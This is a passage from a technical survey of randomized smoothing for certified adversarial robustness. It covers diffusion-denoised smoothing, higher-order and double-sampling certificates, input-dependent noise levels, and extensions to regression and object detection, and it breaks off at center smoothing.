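The jump to 71% doesn't measure the effect of the denoiser alone, because BEiT was much larger than the ResNet-50 of earlier work and was trained on more images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparisons in *DiffSmooth*. They ran the one-step method with a standard ResNet-50, and they fine-tuned BEiT on noisy images and smoothed it without a denoiser. The table compares their certified accuracies, in percent, with the original 2022 result.

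| Classifier | Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | trained on noise | 48.6 | 37.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | diffusion denoiser | 49.0 | 33.0 | 17.4 |
| BEiT | trained on noise | 70.2 | 51.8 | 32.0 |
| BEiT | diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |

At radius 0.5, switching to BEiT adds about 22 percentage points with either method. Switching from training on noise to the diffusion denoiser adds less than one, which is within sampling error for tests on 500 to 1,000 images. The record was therefore mostly due to the larger classifier and its extra training data. The better denoiser still raised the figure for ResNet-50 from 33% in 2020 to 49%. That put denoising level with training on noise, without the 30 passes through the training set for each noise level.

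Carlini and colleagues made a similar separation on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the diffusion denoiser certified 55.7% of images with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, and 63.0% with a larger one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images raised its result to 63.8%, so a little fine-tuning helped about as much as the larger network and extra data combined.

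To find out why a diffusion model denoises better than a network trained for one noise level, they also trained seven models on different ranges of noise. With σ = 0.5 at test time, a classifier labeled 60.1% of denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained only on that level. Accuracy rose to 68.1% when the denoiser was trained on three levels and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

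### Why one step beat many, and when it does not

A diffusion model normally works in hundreds of small steps, and the resulting pictures are sharper. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers recognized the one-step images more often. Bayes' rule helps to explain this. Given a noisy copy x̃, the probability that the original was a particular image z is proportional to

$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-\tilde x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

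where p(z) measures how common such images are in the data. As Zhang and colleagues prove, the one-step output of a well-trained model is close to the average of all these candidates. It is blurry, but it keeps what most of them have in common. The full process instead returns a single candidate drawn at random, and its sharp details may belong to the wrong object. Each of its steps also adds fresh noise, which destroys some of the remaining information about the original.

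The fresh noise seems to do more harm than the extra steps. When Carlini and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise, several steps gave higher accuracy than one. For CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, the smaller classifier's accuracy on denoised copies rose from 35.8% to 53.8%, and the larger one's from 50.8% to 54.0%. The sampler ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. They measured only ordinary accuracy under noise and computed no certificates.

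*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random process but denoises each noisy copy 40 times, taking ten steps each time. It classifies all 40 results and counts the majority class as one vote. If the diffusion model and the classifier were perfect, this inner vote would approach the most probable class given the noisy copy, which is the most accurate prediction possible on average. Extra denoising steps raised certified accuracy when combined with the inner vote but lowered it otherwise. On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 74.0% for the one-step method in the same paper, and 42.2% at radius 2.0, compared with 31.0%. These results used BEiT, but DensePure also improved on the one-step method with a smaller classifier, certifying 61% at radius 0.75 compared with 48%.

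### DiffSmooth, and the time per certified image

DensePure runs the diffusion model, by far its slowest part, 400 times per noisy copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed DiffSmooth to run the classifier repeatedly instead. DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy in one step, makes several new copies of the result by adding fresh, usually weaker noise, and averages the classifier's scores on them. The classifier must have been trained on noisy images.

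The second dose of noise matters because a classifier trained on noisy images does badly on denoised ones. With the noise-trained BEiT, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% on denoised images alone and 77.2% with the extra noise. The denoiser is necessary too. When Zhang and colleagues added a second dose of 0.25 to copies that still had noise of σ = 0.5, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.8% to 32.0%.

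They timed certification on an RTX A6000 graphics card with ResNet-50 and 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. The DensePure entry is an estimate from the same timings.

| Method | Diffusion runs per copy | Classifier runs per copy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 1 | 11 seconds |
| One-step denoising | 1 | 1 | 564 seconds |
| DiffSmooth, 5 extra draws | 1 | 5 | 608 seconds |
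| DiffSmooth, 21 extra draws | 1 | 21 | 776 seconds |
| DensePure | 400 | 40 | about 60 hours |

With a ResNet-50, each sample thus takes about 50 times as long when it is denoised first. This is one reason ImageNet tests with diffusion models use 10,000 copies per image, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, which fits these measurements only if the 1.5 seconds cover the whole batch. On CIFAR-10 their pipeline handled 825 copies a second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

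DiffSmooth can also save time. With 2,000 noisy copies and five extra draws for each, it runs the classifier as often as the one-step method does with 10,000 copies, but it needs only a fifth of the denoising. At radius 0.5 it still certified 75.6% of images, against 71.1% for the one-step method. At radius 1.5 its result fell from 53.0% to 40.1%, because 2,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 2.70σ, which is 1.35 when σ = 0.5. The larger radius therefore requires more noise.

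### When the denoiser invents the wrong object

Heavy noise may leave little of the original object, and the diffusion model then fills the gap with something plausible. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination and suspect that it explains their weak results at large radii. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, distinguish two resulting failures. If the model generates a different object for each noisy copy, the votes scatter and the image gets no certificate. If the background repeatedly leads the model to generate the same wrong object, the votes agree and the smoothed classifier can certify a wrong answer.

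An inner vote like DensePure's can make the second error worse. Suppose the correct class appears in 40% of the candidates for a noisy copy and one wrong class appears in the other 60%. A single draw is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of five draws is right only 32% of the time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found this pattern on 250 ImageNet images with σ between 1.0 and 2.0. Using five draws instead of one raised certified accuracy because easy images gained votes, but it lowered clean accuracy because hard images moved towards the wrong label.

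Jeong and Shin dealt with scattered votes by smoothing at several noise levels, which one diffusion model can serve. Their cascade starts at the highest level and accepts the answer if one class has more than half the vote. Otherwise it tries the next level down. An attacker could now also win by making a higher level, which had abstained, return a wrong class. If the cascade stops at level σ_k with class A, its certified radius is therefore

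$$R=\min\Big\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\;\min_{j>k,\;c\neq A}\sigma_j\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{j,c})\Big\},$$

where p_{j,c} is the share of class c at the higher level σ_j. The second term keeps every wrong class below one half at the levels that the cascade has passed over.

The cascade cannot correct a wrong answer when the votes agree on it. Fine-tuning the diffusion model targets these errors by training it to give consistent results when the original image is recoverable and varied ones when it isn't. In one comparison, the cascade and fine-tuning together raised accuracy on unaltered images from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

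### Adapting the classifier

Even a faithful denoised image is blurrier than the photographs a standard classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) treats this mismatch as a main weakness of the approach, and notes that errors accumulate when denoising takes many steps. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps, as it did on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet this would require first running every training image through the diffusion model. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also fine-tunes existing classifiers on denoised images, taking the classifiers' confidence into account.

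*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) needs no training data. It uses a text-to-image generator as the denoiser and also to make a few synthetic images for adaptation. This improved the certified robustness of classifiers based on CLIP, a model that can sort images into classes described in words.

Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, dropped the denoiser and adapted a large pre-trained classifier to classify noisy images by training a small number of added parameters. One of their methods, LoRA, freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. They gave this product a rank of 2. The approach trains about a thousandth as many parameters as a diffusion denoiser has, and it doesn't need to denoise each copy.

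Their abstract reports certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and over 61% on ImageNet without naming a radius. A comparable classifier without smoothing gets 97.9% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the CIFAR-10 figure must be for very little noise and a radius near zero. It can't be compared with other papers' figures at radii of 0.25 or 0.5.

### Classifiers built from diffusion models

A diffusion model can also do the classifying itself. Some models take a class as an extra input and denoise the picture as if it belonged to that class. A diffusion classifier adds noise to x at many time steps, denoises under each possible class y and picks the class with the smallest error:

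$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;E_{t,Z}\big[w_t\,\|D(x_t,t,y)-x\|_2^2\big],$$

where w_t weights the time steps. A small error means that the model considers x likely for that class. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* proves a limit on how fast these scores can change with x, which gives a certificate even without a vote. To combine the classifier with smoothing, it also derives likelihood bounds for images that are already noisy, so that the classifier can judge each noisy copy directly.

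On CIFAR-10, this certified over 80% of images at radius 0.25 and over 70% at radius 0.5, using a single public diffusion model and no extra data. The difficulty is the amount of computation. In its plain form, the classifier runs the diffusion model once for every class at every time step, so with 1,000 classes, a single noisy copy takes thousands of runs. The same paper reports large reductions in computation.

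### The best certified accuracies to December 2026

The next table gives ImageNet results, in percent, for methods that use BEiT, with the best noise level for each radius. The second row shows the results Xiao and colleagues got when they retested the one-step method on their own selection of images.

| Method | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, 2022 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
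| One-step, second test | 82.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 84.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

The two tests of the one-step method differ by up to nine points. DensePure's lead over DiffSmooth is smaller than that at every radius, so the table doesn't show which is better. DiffSmooth needs far less computation.

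On CIFAR-10, the diffusion classifier has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.25 and 0.5. At radius 1.0, DiffSmooth reached 43.6% with a classifier trained on extra data. DensePure reached 37.4% with a standard classifier. This is slightly lower than the 38.5% that CAT-RS reached by training on noise, without a denoiser or extra data.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has largely built on these methods. At ICLR 2026, Sun and colleagues presented a method that chooses σ for each input on top of one-step denoising. On ImageNet, it achieved relative improvements over earlier methods of that kind of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0, with about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The highest ImageNet results at these radii still appear to be from 2022 and 2023, excluding the figures from Lin and colleagues, which are not valid certificates.

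## From 2020: certificates that use more information, and noise chosen for each input

Since 2020 researchers have tried to get past two restrictions of the standard certificate. First, it uses no information about the base classifier f except its vote. The proofs of its limits, which made it look finished by the middle of 2020, cover only certificates with this restriction. Second, it uses the same noise level σ for every input, even though a clear photograph tolerates much more noise than an ambiguous one.

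### Using the slope of the vote

The noisy copies that reveal the vote share also reveal how steeply it changes as x moves. For Gaussian noise Z, the gradient of the share is

$$\nabla p_A(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[Z\cdot\mathbf 1[f(x+Z)=A]\big].$$

If the copies that vote for A lie mostly on one side of x, the average of their noise vectors points that way. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) each worked out what this average adds to the certificate.

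In the standard worst case f has one flat boundary, and the vote falls as steeply as it possibly can. A gentler measured slope rules that classifier out. The new worst case is a slab, with f returning A between two parallel boundaries and another class on either side. Put x at zero, measure distance along the attack in units of σ, and let the boundaries lie at a and b, with b on the attacker's side. The vote and the slope fix both positions:

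$$\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)=p_A,\qquad \varphi(b)-\varphi(a)=\sigma\,\|\nabla p_A(x)\| .$$

The certified radius is σr, where r solves Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r) = ½. Letting a go to minus infinity gives the half-space and the old radius. The gain over the old radius is largest when the slope is zero, as the table shows (in multiples of σ).

| Winner's share of the vote | Vote alone | Vote and zero slope |
|---|---|---|
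| 60% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Levine and colleagues call this a negative result because their bound is exact and still gains little for images with a strong vote. When the slope is zero, the wrong votes can lie in two regions on opposite sides of x rather than evenly around it, so an attacker can still move x toward half of them. In the earlier example, where f returns B only between −0.613 and 0.613, using the slope at zero raises the certified radius from 0.1 to about 0.43, although no attack can succeed there.

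Measuring the slope takes many noisy copies of each image. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that the whole gradient would need 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer. Their estimator splits the copies into two groups, averages the noise vectors from the copies classified as A in each group, and takes the dot product of the two averages. With 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image, the L2 certificates improved only marginally.

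Gains were larger for L1 attacks and for attacks confined to the red channel. The certified region is narrowest straight down the slope, and an attacker who can change only one entry or one colour usually cannot move in that direction. For L1 attacks, Gaussian noise with this certificate still performed worse than uniform noise.

Levine and colleagues also proposed dipole smoothing, a variant that needs less computation and evaluates f at both x + Z and x − Z. If both copies in a pair get a wrong class, a single flat boundary cannot account for both errors, since they lie in opposite directions from x. The number of samples needed does not depend explicitly on the number of pixels. With a 90% vote, the radius reaches 1.64σ if wrong votes always come in such pairs, but only 1.31σ if they fall independently. The improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were modest and mostly affected images with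 small certificates. Some large certificates shrank slightly, because each pair takes two runs of f but counts as one independent sample.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a Gaussian-smoothed vote share equals its Taylor series everywhere, so in principle all its derivatives at x determine its value at every other input. But even the first derivative is hard to estimate, and nobody has a practical way to estimate the rest.

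### Double sampling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, measured the vote a second time under a different noise distribution. They then looked for the worst classifier that agrees with both votes. Write μ for the density of the first noise around x, ν for that of the second, and μ_δ for the first noise around the attacked input. The worst region for class A consists of the points z where

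$$\mu_\delta(z)<\lambda_1\,\mu(z)+\lambda_2\,\nu(z),$$

with λ₁ and λ₂ chosen to reproduce the two measured votes. Dropping the λ₂ term leaves the ratio test behind the ordinary certificate.

Under one condition the radius grows with the size of the image. Choose a length T such that a Gaussian noise vector is shorter than T with some fixed probability, say one half. The condition is that f returns the right class on essentially every noisy copy whose noise vector is shorter than T. For large enough d, Li and colleagues then prove a certified L2 radius of at least

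$$R\ge 0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d .$$

For an ImageNet image, this radius is about 7.8σ, twice what the standard formula can certify with 100,000 noisy copies. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ at any resolution. The 2020 theorems show that certificates based on one vote cannot scale this way.

The proof does not work with ordinary Gaussian noise, whose vectors nearly all have a length close to σ√d. Li and colleagues smooth with a generalized Gaussian whose density is proportional to

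$$\|z\|^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right),$$

where k is just below d/2 and σ′ keeps the average squared length unchanged. The lengths now vary widely, with many short vectors and a few very long ones. At the setting used for ImageNet, about 57% are shorter than σ√d. If f is right on all of those, class A has a majority from them alone. An attack is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so it barely changes their lengths, and a large one is needed to push enough copies out of the safe ball.

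In tests on 100 ImageNet images, the condition appeared to hold for a significant share. Sampling cannot prove it for any of them, because the condition requires a vote of exactly 100% under the second noise, which no finite sample can establish. In simulations that allowed for sampling error, the growth with √d soon faded, though the radius stayed larger than the standard one.

The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for networks trained and smoothed with the generalized noise. Both certificates use 100,000 copies, and double sampling splits them equally between the two distributions.

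| Training | Certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | standard | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Gaussian augmentation | double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| Consistency | standard | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| Consistency | double sampling | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

The extra calculation took 3 to 11 seconds per image, against about 200 seconds for the sampling on ImageNet. But Li and colleagues found that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate did as well as double sampling or slightly better. They suspect that training methods designed for double sampling would help, since the existing ones all target the standard certificate.

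### How much information would be enough

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether the shrinking radii come from smoothing itself or from the way people certify it. They kept the noise that defines the smoothed classifier fixed and used other noise distributions only to learn about f. The extra measurements do not change the predictions, so they do not reduce accuracy.

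The lower bound on A's share of the vote after an attack can be far below the true share. Suppose f returns A everywhere, so no attack can succeed, and the noise is uniform over a ball. The vote gives no information about f outside the ball, so the certificate must hold even if f returns B there. In high dimension, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a small shift leaves little overlap between the original ball and the shifted one. The lower bound therefore falls towards zero, while A's true share stays at 100%.

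Their main theorem is that finitely many noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the exact one. To prove it, they cover the space with a grid of small cubes and measure the vote under uniform noise on each cube. They count a cube as safe only if f returns A throughout it. As the cubes shrink, the safe ones come closer to filling the region where f returns A.

This is only a proof of possibility. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, and cutting each axis once for a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3,072 cubes. Prior knowledge of the boundary can reduce the number drastically. For example, if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at x, two noise distributions determine its angle. Nobody knows the shape of a deep network's boundary in such detail, and Ettedgui and colleagues left practical certificates to future work.

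They did find signs that the ordinary certificate can be too small for real networks. With uniform noise over a ball, it can be exact only if A's share falls as the ball grows. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. The certificates for those images are provably too small, but the test does not measure by how much.

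### A Lipschitz bound on the base classifier

Delattre and colleagues add a Lipschitz bound on f itself. Suppose f gives class A a score between 0 and 1 that changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the worst case, the score then falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L.

Averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging a sudden drop over Gaussian noise plus uniform noise of width 1/L. With two classes and an average score q for A, the exact radius R therefore solves

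$$P(\sigma Z+V\le R)=q,$$

where Z is a standard Gaussian number and V is uniform between −1/(2L) and 1/(2L). For an average score of 0.9, R is about 1.33σ if the ramp is σ wide and 2.0σ if it is 4σ wide, compared with 1.28σ for a sudden drop. The bound on f helps substantially only when it forces the score to change over several σ.

This certificate needs no extra noisy copies, but a useful L is hard to obtain. Levine and colleagues point out that computing the Lipschitz constant of an unrestricted deep network is NP-hard, and that known upper bounds are typically very large. Networks built to have a small constant avoid this problem, but requiring them removes smoothing's advantage of working with any classifier.

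### Why σ cannot vary freely

A small σ suits an image near a class boundary, and a large σ suits one far from any boundary. The obvious idea is to try several values of σ on each input and keep the one with the largest σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

That number is not a valid certificate. The proof assumes the same noise around x and x + δ, but σ may be different at x + δ under the new rule. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image x gets σ = 0.5, and f returns A within distance 28.16 of x and B beyond, then about 90% of noisy copies fall inside that ball and the formula gives a radius of 0.64. If the rule assigns σ = 0.51 to an image that differs from x by an invisible amount, its noise vectors are 2% longer, only about 39% of the copies land inside the ball, and the majority vote changes to B.

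The earliest repairs, by Alfarra and colleagues in 2020 and Wang and colleagues in 2021, fixed a noise level σ throughout a ball around each test input and kept the balls in memory. A later input that falls inside a stored ball has to use that ball's σ. This restores the guarantee, but predictions depend on which inputs arrived earlier, and the program cannot process inputs in parallel.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, studied a σ that varies continuously and needs no memory. When two inputs use different noise levels, the worst-case region is a ball or the outside of one, instead of a half-space. If σ₀ is the level at x, σ₁ is a smaller level at the attacked input and s = σ₁²/σ₀², no certificate based on the vote can cover that input when

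$$\ln s+1-s<\frac{2\ln(1-p_A)}{d}.$$

This condition does not depend on the distance between the inputs, so the certificate fails however close they are. The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the condition does not rule out.

| Winner's share of the vote | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 99% | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 99.9% | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

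A CIFAR-10 image with 99.9% of the vote at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.55 under fixed noise. If the noise varies by input, certifying even a radius of 1 requires that no input within that distance have a σ more than 4.7% below the image's. The practical limit is tighter, because this figure covers only the change in σ and not the distance between the inputs. Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method that changes σ slowly enough, but Anderson and colleagues judged that the method brought no notable gain in certified accuracy over fixed noise.

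Two later methods adapt the noise to each input without letting σ drift. One, the cascade of Jeong and Shin, tries a few fixed noise levels from largest to smallest. Sun and colleagues object that it stops at the largest level that works, which often doesn't give the largest certified radius.

In 2024 Lyu and colleagues used two independent noisy copies of each image, one to choose which pixels to keep and the other to classify the image from those pixels. The noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ satisfy 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² = 1/σ² for a fixed σ, so the two copies together reveal as much about the image as one copy with noise level σ. This method helps against L-infinity attacks, because if each pixel changes by at most r, the change to m kept pixels has an L2 length of at most r√m. The benefit does not carry over to L2 attacks, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change in the kept pixels.

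### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun and colleagues, at ICLR 2026, used a second smoothed classifier to choose σ. Their theorem requires σ to stay constant only near the input. Suppose every input within distance R_σ of x gets the same noise level σ(x). Then the prediction cannot change within

$$R=\min\big\{R_\sigma,\;\sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big\}.$$

Every input inside the smaller of the two balls uses the same noise, so the ordinary certificate applies regardless of how σ varies farther away. Sun and colleagues say they avoid the limits described by Súkeník and colleagues because their proof is based on Lipschitz continuity. But the decisive difference seems to be the simpler fact that the noise is constant inside their certified ball, whereas those limits concern noise that changes there.

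To guarantee a constant σ, they treat the choice of noise level as a classification problem. On CIFAR-10 the "classes" are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A network called the variance estimator votes on noisy copies of the image, all made with a fixed level of 1.0. Certification then has three steps:

1. Certify the estimator's choice with failure probability α/2. This gives σ(x) and R_σ.
2. Add noise of level σ(x) to new copies, and certify the image's class with failure probability α/2.
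3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

If the estimator's choice of noise is certified to stay the same within a distance of 0.9, and the class within 1.2, the combined certified radius is 0.9. Splitting α between the two certificates keeps the chance that either is wrong to at most α, even if their errors are related. The split barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 1 and 99% of the vote.

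To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first measured the radius of each training image at every candidate noise level, using 100 noisy copies. They then used soft labels proportional to the exponentials of those radii. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gives the middle level a target of 71%, while one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives it only 36%, because choosing the wrong level would reduce the radius by only 0.1. Consistency regularization makes the estimator's choice hold over a wider ball around each image. Finally, they fine-tuned the image classifier at the levels the estimator chose.

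Both stages put a diffusion denoiser in front of their networks. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, measured with 10,000 noisy copies. The fixed levels and the first dual row use the same classifier without fine-tuning.

| Method | Unaltered | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
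| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

The fine-tuned version beats the cascade at every certified radius shown but is six points less accurate on unaltered images. For any single radius up to 1.25, a fixed noise level chosen for that radius, even without fine-tuning, does better than the dual method. However, the dual method gives useful certificates at both 0.5 and 2.0 with one classifier, which none of the fixed levels does as well.

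On ImageNet the candidate levels were 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

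Here, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 certifies more images than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. At 2.0, the cascade certifies 25.2% of images and the dual method 17.0%. This radius is hard for the dual method because its estimator must choose σ = 1.0, since 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius of more than about 1.6. The estimator's choice must also stay the same for all perturbations up to 2.0, which requires 97.7% of its vote.

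Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The cascade averaged 20.2 seconds, but an image that went through all three levels took 42.2. Measuring the best noise level for the ImageNet training images took 128 graphics cards about 42 hours, or roughly 5,400 card-hours. Tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that this could be reduced, since training the estimator on a fifth of the images barely changed the results.

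When Sun and colleagues added a fourth noise level, 0.75, to the three candidates for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.3% to 35.0% without fine-tuning. They suggest that choosing among more closely spaced levels is harder to get right and to certify. With only 0.25 and 0.5 as candidates, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 48.4%, but no image had a certificate at radius 1.75.

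### Routing between experts

The theorem also allows a different classifier at each noise level, because every input in the certified ball goes to the same classifier. The estimator can then route inputs among networks that other people have already trained. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues routed inputs between a standard network and a robust one, with a deterministic certificate for the router. Smoothing the router allows larger networks and routing among more than two of them.

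Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing off-the-shelf experts with stronger ones improved the combined classifier, and only the router needed new training. The router cannot enlarge an expert's certified radius, and it reduces that radius whenever its own is smaller. Better experts therefore help only on images where the choice of expert is itself robust.

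## From 2020: regression, detection, segmentation, policies and language models

In 2020 almost every smoothing certificate still applied to a classifier that gives one label per input. Many systems instead return a number, a set of boxes, a label for every pixel, a series of actions or a paragraph of text. Voting doesn't work when every noisy copy gives a slightly different output, but the half-space argument applies to any yes-or-no statement about the output of f. If the statement holds for a share p of the noisy copies of x, then after an attacker moves x by an L2 distance of at most ε, it holds for a share between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). Extending smoothing to a new kind of output therefore mostly means finding suitable yes-or-no statements about that output.

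### Regression: averages and medians

A regression model predicts a number. The obvious way to smooth it is to average its outputs over noisy copies, but Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, showed that this gives weak guarantees. If the outputs lie between l and u and their average at x is m, the proof only places the average after an attack between the two values of

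$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{m-l}{u-l}\Big)\pm\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose f predicts the left edge of an object in an image 640 pixels wide, and its average prediction over the noisy copies is 320. Under an attack of length 0.5σ, the average is guaranteed to stay between 197 and 443. The range is this wide even if every prediction is within a few pixels of 320, because the bound uses only the average, which would also be 320 if f returned 0 half the time and 640 the other half. If the output has no known limits, the average gives no bound.

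Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. Let b be the 69th percentile of the outputs at x, so that 69% of noisy copies give b or less. Since Φ⁻¹(0.69) is about 0.5, an attack of length 0.5σ leaves at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50%, of the outputs at or below b, so the new median cannot exceed b. It also cannot fall below the original 31st percentile, by the same argument in the other direction. For an attack of any length ε, the median stays between the original percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

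If the predicted edges follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, those two percentiles are 2.5 pixels on either side of 320. The range is about a fiftieth as wide as the one for the average, and it doesn't depend on the width of the image. A program estimates the percentiles by sorting the sampled outputs and picking ranks slightly further out, which it chooses with a binomial calculation like the one behind the Clopper-Pearson bound.

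In 2024 Rekavandi and colleagues used the trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards a share of the outputs at each end and averages the rest, so the user can trade some of the median's robustness for accuracy. Other work still uses plain averages. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) develops certificates for them, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) studies them as a defence for models that forecast movement.

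### Boxes around objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label. Chiang and colleagues treated the label and the four edges of each box as five numbers and smoothed each with a median. But the list has no fixed length or order. If a dog appears in only some noisy copies, every box after it in the list moves by one place, and the medians mix up different objects. They therefore sorted the boxes by position, grouped them by label and by the part of the image they were in, and filled empty places with infinity.

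A box counts as certifiably correct if its label cannot change and it overlaps the true box by at least half even in its worst allowed position. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives average precision, a standard score that rewards finding the real objects without reporting false ones. The detector is YOLOv3, tested on 5,000 images with σ = 0.25.

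| Version | Unaltered images | Certified for L2 changes below 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted and grouped, no denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Smoothed, sorted only, with denoiser | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted and grouped, with denoiser | 32.0% | 4.2% |

The certified score is so low partly because 0.36 is 1.44σ, so the relevant percentiles are about 7.5% and 92.5%. If an object's place in the list is empty in more than 7.5% of the noisy copies, the upper bound is infinite and the box gets no certificate. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that the bound was probably quite loose. But the attack may also have been weak, because it used only five noisy copies to estimate each gradient.

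### Center smoothing for other structured outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) treats the whole output as one point in a space with a distance defined between any two outputs. It finds the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, and returns the ball's centre.

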